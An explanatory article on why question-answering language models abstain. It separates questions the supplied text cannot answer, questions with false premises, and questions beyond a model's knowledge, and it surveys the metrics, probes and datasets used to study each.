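# Unanswerable, false-premise and out-of-knowledge questions as distinct reasons for language models to abstain

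## When and how a question-answering system abstains

A question-answering system answers questions asked in ordinary language. Most are now large language models, which learn to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. They can therefore produce a fluent reply to almost any question, including those they should not answer directly. A system abstains when it withholds a direct answer. It may reply "I don't know", tell the user that the available text does not contain the answer, or challenge the question itself.

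A direct answer can be wrong or unsupported for three reasons. The text the system works from may not contain the answer. The question may assume something false, or set conditions that are contradictory or too loose to determine a single answer. Or the question may be sound and have a recorded answer, but this particular model would get it wrong.

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a matter of degree, so that a model that declines but then guesses anyway has partially abstained. The survey groups ambiguous questions and missing context together as reasons that concern the query, and considers the model's own knowledge separately. It also covers refusals on ethical grounds, which depend on whether an answer would do harm and are a different subject.

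Abstention is older than language models. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1972) was a program that moved toy blocks on command. In the sample dialogue in Cardiff University's *Winograd's SHRDLU*, it was told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were three, and it replied, "I DON'T UNDERSTAND WHICH PYRAMID YOU MEAN". *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) notes that the story-reading program QUALM (1977) abstained when it could find no chain of reasoning to support an answer.

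### Where the answer may come from

Whether a system should abstain depends partly on which sources it may use. In reading comprehension, the system receives a passage with the question and answers from that passage.

In closed-book question answering, the model receives only the question and must answer from what training stored in its parameters, or numerical weights. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compare this to a student who must memorise the material before an exam. Their best version of Google's T5 model, with about 11 billion parameters, correctly answered 61.6% of the test questions in TriviaQA, a collection from quiz-league websites. When the model was uncertain, it tended to produce realistic-looking wrong answers.

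In the open-book version, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the extracts that best match the question. The answer can then come from the extracts or from the model's memory, and the operator's instructions specify which source is acceptable.

Those instructions can strongly affect whether a model abstains. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model instructed to answer only from the retrieved context. It abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages. With no passages, and necessarily with a different instruction, the same model answered 83.7% of questions correctly. For example, it could name the San Francisco 49ers from memory as Kaepernick's team, but it replied "Not enough information" when the retrieved passages were off-topic. That abstention is correct for a tool that may rely only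 on a case file, but for a general assistant it is over-refusal, which means abstaining on a question that the system could have answered correctly.

### Three questions about Marie Curie

Suppose a system is given this passage: "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911."

A user asks where Marie Curie was born. The answer is Warsaw, according to the Nobel Prize website's facts page, *Marie Curie*, but nothing in the passage the system was given supports it. The question is unanswerable from the passage, even if a person or model could answer it without the passage. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, are of this kind.

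The user then asks when she won the Nobel Peace Prize. She never did; her prizes were the two in the passage. The question has a false presupposition, because it assumes that she won the Peace Prize and has no direct answer unless she did. A good reply corrects this premise. Any year would be wrong, and "The passage does not give the date" would also be a poor reply, because it leaves the user believing that there is a date to find.

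The last question comes without a passage: on what date did Curie defend her doctoral thesis? She defended it at the Sorbonne on 25 June 1903, according to a caption in the same website's photo gallery, also titled *Marie Curie*. The question is sound and its answer is public, but a given model may still lack the date and produce a different one if pressed. The question is out-of-knowledge for that model, though it may be easy for another.

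Three conditions capture what goes wrong in these cases. In the notation below, q is a question, p a passage and m a model.

| Condition | True when | Depends on | Curie question where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| S(q,p) | passage p supports an answer to q | the question and the text | her birthplace |
| T(q) | what q presupposes is true | the question and the world | the date of her Peace Prize |
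| K(q,m) | m would answer q correctly if forced | the question and the model | the date of her thesis defence, for some models |

The letters in brackets also indicate which changes could help. Adding Curie's birthplace to the passage makes S true for the birthplace question. Replacing the model or training it further can make K true for the thesis question. Neither change can produce a correct date for the Peace Prize. A question can fail one condition or several.

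Kamath and colleagues distinguish S from K. A system that recognises unanswerable questions should abstain when no system or person could infer an answer from the passage, while a system that guards against its own errors should abstain when it would give a wrong answer if forced to respond. Because K depends on what the model would answer if forced, it can be measured by making the model answer and marking the result.

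Automatic marking can reject correct answers. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 of T5's answers that had been marked wrong automatically, and found that only 62% were wrong. Another 20 differed from the reference answer only in phrasing, 20 were correct but missing from the answer key, and 17 were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article they refer to. Estimates of what a model knows therefore depend partly on the quality of the answer key.

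A system can also easily mistake a gap in its own information for a false premise. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, letting them use both memory and retrieved documents. One question was how many armor points "copper horse armor" provides. The answer is four, but the game's wiki did not document the item until July 2025, and the documents available to the models stopped in March of that year.

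The replies went three ways:

- Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item existed.
- Qwen3 32B declared that no such item existed, gave zero points, and offered the figure for golden horse armor instead.
- Llama 3.3 70B, working without documents, invented a figure of eight.

Thakur and colleagues accept only Gemma's reply as a correct abstention. They call Qwen's reply a premise denial because the model rejected an assumption it could not check. Qwen's reply was wrong because copper horse armor exists, though the same kind of reply would have been right for the question about Curie's Peace Prize, which she never won.

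### Selective prediction

The usual way to make a model abstain is to compare its confidence with a threshold, without working out which condition has failed. In selective prediction, as Kamath and colleagues describe it, the model produces an answer and a confidence score c, and the operator sets a threshold γ. The system gives the answer if c is at least γ and abstains otherwise.

A system can calculate the score in several ways. Kamath and colleagues' simplest method uses the model's answer-confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Other methods ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

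Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The table shows an invented test of ten questions, sorted by confidence. Each row gives the coverage and risk with the threshold set at that row's score.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.91 | right | 30% | 0% |
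| 0.86 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.80 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.71 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.62 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.50 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

With no threshold, the system answers all ten questions and gets four wrong. With a threshold of 0.71, it answers six and gets one wrong, so coverage is 60% and risk is one in six. With a threshold of 0.91, it makes no errors but leaves seven questions unanswered.

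Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that with N questions and no ties in confidence, coverage changes in steps of 1/N, which is 10 percentage points here. Risk usually rises with coverage, though not at every step. In the table, it falls from 25% to 17% when lowering the threshold adds two correct answers with less confidence than the wrong answer at 0.86.

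Researchers often reduce the curve to a single figure. One choice is the largest coverage available at a tolerable risk. In the table, an operator who accepts one error in five can reach 60% coverage. Another choice is the area under the curve, where lower is better. Here it is about 0.19, calculated as the average risk over the ten rows. A score that ranked all six right answers above all four wrong ones would lower this to 0.11, while random ordering would give 0.40 on average.

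This procedure doesn't record why an answer was wrong. Suppose the wrong answer at 0.86 gave a year for Curie's Peace Prize, which she never won. To suppress it, the operator has to raise the threshold above 0.86, which also suppresses the correct answers at 0.80 and 0.71. The user then gets the same refusal for all of these questions and isn't told that one of them rested on a false premise.

### AUROC and probes

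The risk-coverage curve depends both on how often the model is right and on how well its score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the second. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The test above has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

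AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.83, but the numbers would no longer be believable as probabilities. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so about 70% of answers with a confidence of 0.7 should be right. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, chose AUROC because the percentages that models state are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative.

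In tests of three open models that write out long reasoning before answering, a single stated confidence gave an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in other technical subjects and 0.69 in the humanities, with law as low as 0.57. Sampling two answers per question and averaging the stated confidence with the agreement between the answers raised those averages to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75. Such a score is useful for choosing a threshold, but it still ranks many wrong answers above right ones.

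AUROC applies to any two classes. The same score can have quite different AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers and for separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so a reported value means little unless you know which classes the researchers compared.

A score can also come from a language model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

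Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a probe for something very close to K. They recorded a model's activations at the last word fragment of each question, before the model had produced any of its answer. Then they let it answer, with random variation switched off, and marked the result. Averaging the activations separately for the two groups gave two points, μ_true for questions the model got right and μ_false for those it got wrong. The direction from one to the other is

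w = μ_true − μ_false

and a new question's score is the position of its activations h along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Only 160 questions were needed to build a robust probe. Across six models, probes built on TriviaQA also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, and were more accurate than the models' stated confidence or classifiers that saw only the question's wording. On TriviaQA itself, a wording-only classifier did slightly better than the probe, so some of a trivia question's difficulty can be predicted without looking inside the model. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the probes performed near chance.

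A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, warns that the information may be left over from earlier processing, or that the probe may have detected something that accompanies the property, such as how common the words are. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how accurate it still is. A more direct test is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the removed information probably contributed to the behaviour, although removal can also damage other information. No change is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

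## Questions the supplied text does not answer

A question is unanswerable from a passage when no reader, however able, could work out the answer from it. For example, no one could work out Marie Curie's birthplace from the passage about her Nobel Prizes.

People who label such questions have to set aside what they already know. Annotators for *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) had to judge only whether the paragraph contained the answer, not whether the question had one in general.

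That rule is hard to apply because understanding any text takes some background knowledge. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, gives the example of a sentence in which Union forces confront a Confederate army at the Battle of Olustee. Many American readers could name the war, although the sentence does not. Fewer could do so from a sentence about the Battle of the White Mountain and its commanders, though Czech readers might do better. So "no readers could answer" needs a limit on what knowledge readers may use. The limit has to allow ordinary inference and exclude recalling the missing fact from memory, but the Olustee example falls between the two. Davis suspects that dataset builders avoid such questions, partly because human judges would probably disagree about them.

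A passage can also contain the words of an answer without supporting it. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports cases labelled answerable in which the answer appeared in the passage but not in connection with what the question asked.

### SQuAD 2.0

In SQuAD 1.1, the 2016 version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, every question came with a Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer word for word. A system could therefore do well by picking the words that seemed most related to the question, without checking that they answered it. To prevent this, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs.

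For each paragraph, crowdworkers wrote up to five new questions that nobody could answer from that paragraph alone. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The workers also saw the existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write similar ones. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, which it does not name. A worker asked for the treaty's name, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act was the plausible wrong answer.

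Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of the unanswerable questions and sorted them as follows.

| Category | What the passage contains | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Hospital pharmacies have outsourced risky preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" | 9% |
| Antonym | The extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforest spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" | 20% |
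| Entity swap | A sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report | The projection in the fourth report | 21% |
| Mutual exclusion | The broadcaster BSkyB waived a charge for customers with two or more premium channels | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" | 15% |
| Impossible condition | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought at Olustee, then returned and held the city | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" | 4% |
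| Other neutral | A 2011 study blamed a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* for the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" | 24% |
| Answerable after all | The answer, despite the label | (labelling mistakes) | 7% |

The *Y. pestis* question is the clearest case of missing text, because someone did discover the bacterium but the passage omits the discoverer's name. The Jacksonville question conflicts with its passage, and Davis counts every category except the mistakes as a form of invalid premise.

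The new questions were hard for the systems of the time. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0. The strongest design they tested, DocumentQA with ELMo, scored 66.3% when trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0, compared with a previously reported 85.8% on SQuAD 1.1. People scored 89.5% on SQuAD 2.0, and a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9%. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that the crowdworkers had marked.

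### Results on SQuAD 2.0 since 2018

Models have since passed the human score. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested several models on 10,000 of the dataset's questions, 5,010 of them unanswerable. With instructions but no special training, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 8.5% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 11.3%. Smaller open models did much worse, with Llama 3 8B answering 51.1%.

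Further training on SQuAD 2.0 reduced the figure for Llama 3.3 70B from 28.9% to 5.4%. The model then gave exactly the expected response to 94.2% of all the questions, compared with 86.8% for people on the official test set, which contains different questions. Training was less effective in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026). After learning from the outputs of other models, a Qwen3 and a Llama model abstained correctly on only about 72% and 73% of the unanswerable questions.

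Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Sekharan and colleagues gave another model, gpt-6-luna, each passage and question with Claude's or Gemini's answer, but not the official label. It judged over 90% of their answers to supposedly unanswerable questions to be supported and complete. If the 7% error rate that Rajpurkar and colleagues found holds for the whole set, about 350 of the 5,010 questions are answerable, and Claude answered only 426. But the judge was also a language model and could have accepted the same plausible wrong answers. Nobody checked its verdicts by hand, so the number of real errors among the 426 is unknown.

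### Ways of making unanswerable questions

A negative is a question paired with a text that does not answer it. Researchers can make negatives in several ways, and each tends to leave cues that let a model predict which questions are negatives without checking whether the text answers them.

Unanswerable questions written by people share many words with their passages, so word overlap alone doesn't identify them. Overlap can still mislead a model trained on them. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 on answerable questions. They added a sentence to each passage that nearly repeated the question but had "not" before an adjective. The original answer was still there, yet F1 fell by 57 to 61 points. In roughly four cases in ten, the model switched from a correct answer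 to "unanswerable". Tran and colleagues think such models find the sentence that most resembles the question and judge mainly by it.

A program can make an answerable question unanswerable by rule, changing a name or number or replacing a word with its antonym. Rajpurkar and colleagues found these questions much easier for models than unanswerable ones written by people. The best system scored 89.6% F1 on a mixture of answerable and rule-edited questions, against 67.6% on SQuAD 2.0's development set, where people wrote the unanswerable questions. The edits follow a few patterns, which a model can learn.

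**Retrieved or random passages.** Another easy method keeps the question and supplies a different passage. When Rajpurkar and colleagues used other paragraphs from the same article, chosen for the words they shared with the question, the best system scored 83.0%. The paragraphs were often not very relevant, so the mismatch was easy to spot. This method can also produce wrong labels, because a different paragraph may contain the answer in other words.

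Random passages leave an even stronger cue. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained a T5 model to abstain when a question came with a random passage, and it did so 98.0% of the time. They then had ChatGPT write passages that discussed the question without answering it. For a question about who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, the passage praised the performance but never named the actor. The model abstained on only 1.1% of these passages. It had apparently learned to detect irrelevant passages rather than missing answers. After they added SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to the training, it abstained on 99.9% of the related passages.

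The extreme version removes the passage. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers usually learned less from examples with no passage than from examples with a real passage that lacked the answer.

**Deleting the answer.** A dataset builder can also remove the sentence with the answer, or cut the text off before it. *Discourse Comprehension* (2021) describes articles cut to their first 12 sentences, with questions labelled unanswerable if their answers came later. A model predicted the label correctly for 84% of test questions made this way, but for only 67% of questions from another collection, INQUISITIVE. The drop suggests that the model had learned something specific to the cut articles, though the questions in the two collections also differed. If only one sentence is deleted, the answer may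 still follow from the rest of the passage. The deleted sentence is also often the one most like the question, so a model can learn to treat low word overlap between the question and the passage as a sign that the question is unanswerable.

**Swapping a supporting paragraph.** *MuSiQue* (2021) introduced questions that take two to four steps to answer. One asks for the year in which Napoleon occupied a city. It identifies the city only as the place where a woman died whose daughter introduced the Louis XVI style at court. The reader has to get from the style to Marie Antoinette, then to her mother Maria Theresa, then to Vienna, where Maria Theresa died, and finally to 1805. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. *MuSiQue* makes an unanswerable twin of a question by picking one step and assembling the paragraphs so that none contains its answer. If the third step were picked, for instance,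 none of the paragraphs would mention Vienna.

The twins have identical questions, so the wording cannot reveal the label. Any remaining cue has to be in the paragraphs, which differ only slightly. A model that misjudges either twin gets no credit for both. A manual check agreed with the labels on 45 of 50 items. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) contrasts this kind of missing information, which the text does not signal, with unanswerable items made by replacing the supporting passages in HotpotQA, another multi-step dataset, with misleading ones.

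Some unanswerable questions arise naturally. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and TyDi QA consists of questions that native speakers of 11 languages wrote because they wanted to know the answer. For both datasets, annotators looked for the answer on a Wikipedia page and often found none. They labeled about half the training questions in Natural Questions and 60% of those in TyDi QA unanswerable. The label is broader than the definition above, because annotators also used it when the answer was spread over several paragraphs.

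These questions contain unintended cues that they are unanswerable. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, classified 450 unanswerable items from Natural Questions and found that 38% were badly formed, such as "the judds love can build a bridge album", while 3% had false premises. A model can reject the badly formed ones without using the page. To measure such cues, Asai and Choi compared a classifier trained on the question alone with systems that also received the text.

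| Dataset | Always choosing the commoner label | Question only | Question and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

The wording helps somewhat in all three. The text helps most on SQuAD 2.0, where it is a single paragraph and the worker wrote the question to be clearly unanswerable from it. With real searches, the system has to read a whole page, and it may answer wrongly if the page is only related to the question. When asked who sang "Angel of My Life", one system confidently named Billy Joel because the page was about his song "My Life".

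Cues in a question's wording can be much stronger than this. On RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents, Zhang and colleagues separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.982 using the question alone. A high score on such a dataset is poor evidence that a model has compared the question with the text.

### Sufficient context in retrieval

The text that a retrieval-augmented system finds may contain the whole answer, part of it, or only related material. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define when it contains enough. For a question Q and a context C,

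C is sufficient for Q ⇔ there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C.

This is the condition S(q,p) with the retrieved text as the passage. It requires only that some such answer exists, so a system can check it without an answer key. The text must also settle any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille this weekend.

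Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the definition automatically. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples, compared with 81% for checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text.

Sufficient text doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The definition does not require the text to be true, so a page that wrongly gave Curie's birthplace as Kraków would be sufficient for the birthplace question, and a model that read it correctly would give the wrong city. Models can also fail to combine the facts, especially when the question takes several steps or arithmetic. In the tests by Joren and colleagues, models with sufficient context usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions, and better retrieval would not have prevented those errors.

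Models can also answer correctly when the supplied text is insufficient. The leading models of 2024 were right on 35% to 62% of questions without sufficient context. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to memory, but some of the questions were yes-or-no, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases, the model filled a gap in the text. One question asked which role an actress in *Claudine's Return* had played in *Married... with Children*. The text listed the actresses but not their roles, so a model that knew the roles could answer. If the operator allows answers from memory, abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

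Retrieved text also made these models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without retrieved text to 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since the text answered some of the questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when it did not.

Joren and colleagues then combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer and abstained when the combined score was too low. For most models and datasets, this gave more accurate answers than confidence alone at the same coverage. The gain was over 10% for Gemma 27B in one range on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, adding the sufficiency label brought no improvement.

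### Missing options and missing text

Multiple-choice tests can also remove the answer by taking the right option off the list. In October 2026, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues published such a test, ArcticAbstain, in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. It has 194 questions based on findings from Arctic research papers. In one version, the options are the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaces the right one, so abstaining is the only correct choice. Picking a wrong option in this version is a false commitment.

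Eight models answered both versions three times at high reasoning effort.

| Model | Abstained with the right option present | False commitment with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% |
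| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% |

Removing the right option raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. After correction for multiple comparisons, the increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points). The models therefore differed mostly in how readily they abstained overall. Language models generated the questions and wrong options, which were checked automatically but not reviewed by Arctic experts, so some answers counted as wrong may be defensible.

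Missing text and a missing correct option are separate problems. ArcticAbstain gives the model neither a passage nor the correct option, though each question has an answer in the paper it came from. Supplying that paper would make the question answerable from the text, but the correct option would still be missing. Restoring the option would let the model choose correctly without giving it any more evidence.

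The two tests also require different knowledge. A model can detect that a passage lacks an answer by reading the passage, without prior knowledge of the answer, but to detect that a list lacks the right option it needs to have the answer or be able to rule out every option. The published rates imply that ChatGPT 5.6 Terra chose the right option only about 52% of the time when it was listed, so on many of the other questions it probably lacked the knowledge to detect that the right option was missing.

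A model should also reply "the text does not tell" when the passage is missing and "none of these is right" when the correct option is missing, but ArcticAbstain offers a single abstention option that also covers "I don't know". ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions when the correct option was present and on 74.1% after it was removed, so most of the abstentions after removal probably reflect uncertainty about Arctic science rather than detection of the missing option.

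## Questions with a false or ill-posed premise

The question about Marie Curie's Nobel Peace Prize fails because of what it takes for granted, which philosophers and linguists call its presupposition.

### What a question presupposes

The idea draws heavily on P. F. Strawson's essay "On Referring" (1950), which discusses sentences about the king of France said when France has no king. Bertrand Russell had treated such a sentence as false because its meaning includes the claim that a king exists. Strawson replied that the speaker takes the king's existence for granted rather than claiming it, and that if there is no king, the question of whether the sentence is true or false does not arise.

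The logician Nuel Belnap later applied the idea to questions. A direct answer is a reply of the kind the question asks for, such as a date for "when" or a name for "who". In Belnap's sense,

q presupposes P ⇔ q can have a true direct answer only if P is true.

Every direct answer to the Peace Prize question implies that Curie won it, so all of them are false.

Many presuppositions are visible in a question's wording. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) wrote a program to extract them from wh-questions, which ask "who", "which", "when" and so on. The program replaces the question word with "some" and turns the question into a statement, so the paper's title becomes "Some linguist invented the lightbulb". It also searches for other expressions that carry presuppositions, called triggers.

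| Trigger | Question | Presupposition |
|---|---|---|
| Question word | Which philosopher advocated the idea of return to nature? | Some philosopher advocated it |
| "The" | When is the year of the cat in the Chinese zodiac? | The zodiac has a year of the cat, and only one |
| Verb such as "discover" or "prove" | When was it discovered that the sun rotates? | The sun rotates |
| Possessive | What do the colors on Ecuador's flag mean? | Ecuador has a flag |

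The Chinese zodiac has no cat, so the second question has no direct answer.

Negating a sentence normally preserves its presuppositions. "I like my sister" and "I don't like my sister" both presuppose that the speaker has a sister, and so would a question about her. But not every context preserves them. "Who does Pip believe is Estella's mother?" is about what Pip believes, yet a program that treats every possessive alike will still extract "Estella has a mother". The same rule turns "bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree. One of the researchers checked 162 of the program's outputs and found that 134 were valid presuppositions.

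Some assumptions have no linguistic trigger. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader, pragmatic notion of presupposition, which covers whatever the speaker would expect everyone in the conversation to accept. One example asks how martial artists can punch a cement block without breaking a hand. The question doesn't mention that the blocks are strong, but someone who didn't assume so would be unlikely to ask it. Whether a person has made such an assumption is open to debate, and people who label these questions sometimes disagree.

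### Why a correction is better than silence

Declining to answer a question with a false presupposition is safe, but it leaves the user's mistaken belief in place.

Jerrold Kaplan studied this problem in the 1970s, in work on answering database queries. Suppose someone asks which students failed a course in a term when nobody taught it. An empty list would be a true answer, but the user would probably conclude that everybody passed. As Yu and colleagues describe it, Kaplan proposed replying with the negated presupposition, which he called a corrective indirect response. Here, the system would reply that nobody taught the course that term. The correction also makes follow-up questions unnecessary, such as who passed and what the average grade was.

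Search engines often answered questions with false premises as if the premises were true. In January 2021, Kim and colleagues asked Google which linguist invented the lightbulb and got Thomas Edison. Bing gave 1896 as the year Marie Curie discovered uranium, though she did not discover it.

One study tested which replies users prefer by showing five raters pairs of possible replies to 100 questions with failed presuppositions. For a question about where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, one reply said only that the question was unanswerable. Another explained that the system could not verify that anyone sells them. A third gave an irrelevant fact about the squirrel as its reason, to check whether raters just liked longer replies. The raters preferred the explanation based on the presupposition to every alternative, including an answer from a system that searched all of Wikipedia. People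 wrote those explanations, so the study shows that a good correction is valuable, but not that a system could produce one.

### Unverifiable in a document or false in the world

Kim and colleagues also examined how often failed presuppositions explain why a question is unanswerable. Two of them read 100 unanswerable wh-questions from Natural Questions and agreed that 30 had a presupposition that the accompanying Wikipedia page did not support. Since wh-questions make up about 69% of the set they drew from, they estimated that about 21% of all unanswerable questions in the set have such a presupposition.

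That is far more than the 3% of unanswerable Natural Questions items in which Asai and Choi found false premises. Yu and colleagues, using their own definition, put the share at under 5% of the dataset's questions. Differences in sampling and judgment may explain part of the gap, but the studies also measured different things. A presupposition is unverifiable in a document that neither states nor implies it, while its falsity depends on the facts, regardless of the document.

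False premises are often also unverifiable from the documents a model receives. One question, for example, is about the stock symbol of Mars, the candy company. Mars is privately owned and has no stock symbol, and its Wikipedia page doesn't mention one. But an unverifiable premise can also be true. In *DeclineCraft*, the models couldn't verify from their documents that copper horse armor existed, though it did. Documents rarely state that something doesn't exist, so a missing mention doesn't show whether the thing is nonexistent or the document just leaves it out.

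An unverifiable presupposition is therefore a kind of missing text. A passage that supported an answer would also support what the answer presupposes, so S(q,p) fails, but T(q), the truth of the presuppositions, remains undecided. Kim and colleagues worded their system's replies accordingly. Asked when *Back to the Future Part 4* comes out, it would reply that it could not verify that the film will come out, rather than that there is no such film.

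Their system extracted the presuppositions, checked each against the page, and put any that failed into a template for the reply. Checking was the hard part. They labelled 462 presuppositions by hand as verifiable or not and tested several models on about half of them. The best model was right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for always choosing the more common label. Its lead was larger on macro F1, which gives both labels equal weight, where it scored 0.60 against 0.44.

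Adding the presuppositions and the automatic verdicts to the input of a question-answering model raised its accuracy at recognising unanswerable questions only from 69.5% to 70.3%. Some corrections were sensible. For example, when asked who played David Brent's girlfriend in *The Office*, the original model named an actress, although the page mentioned no girlfriend. The modified model labelled the question unanswerable.

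### False premises in real questions

Researchers studying factually false premises need questions from people who believe them. Yu and colleagues collected theirs from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Their dataset, CREPE, has 8,466 labelled questions, about a quarter of which contain a false presupposition.

The annotators relied on the comment with the most votes, because checking every assumption against all human knowledge would have been impractical. They decided whether the comment exposed a false presupposition in the question. If it did, they wrote down the presupposition and a correction. Two annotators judged each question, and a third broke ties.

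Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of the false presuppositions by type. The questions below are shortened.

| What is false | Share | Question | Correction from the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the question says happens | 30% | How is current stored in power plants? | It isn't stored; the grid balances supply and demand |
| A property | 22% | How do martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking a hand? | The blocks are not very strong |
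| A link between facts | 22% | With today's technology, why can't we reproduce Roman concrete? | The recipe was lost; technology is not the obstacle |
| A stated clause | 14% | If water must reach 100 degrees to become steam, why don't saunas burn you? | Water vapor can exist at many temperatures |
| The existence of something | 6% | What uses the missing 70GB on a 1TB disk? | Nothing; the two figures use different units |
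| A generalisation with exceptions | 4% | How do insects survive winter with such short lives? | Some of them live longer |

The remaining 2% was a labelling mistake.

Several of these corrections also explain what the person wanted to understand. Learning that the blocks are weak, for example, mostly answers the question about the martial artist's hand. But a correction can also leave part of a question unanswered. The premise of the insect question is true of some insects, so a good reply would correct the generalisation and then describe how those insects survive the winter.

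The share of false presuppositions also depends on how strictly researchers define them. Yu and colleagues report that another group found only 10% on the same forum because it did not count questions whose premise a comment only partly rejected. Popular comments are not always accurate. The one about the disk converts a terabyte to 0.93 tebibytes instead of 0.91, but its main point, that the disk has no hidden space, is correct.

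CREPE has two tasks. In the detection task, a system decides whether a question contains a false presupposition. In the writing task, it states the presupposition and corrects it. Each task has an easier version in which the system also receives the comment, so it doesn't have to find the evidence itself. Systems in 2022 were moderately good at identifying what a question presupposed but much worse at deciding whether that presupposition was true, largely because they could not find the right evidence. Passages on the question's general topic were not enough. For example, a page about Newton's laws helps with a misunderstanding of equal and opposite reactions only if it explains that the two forces act on different objects.

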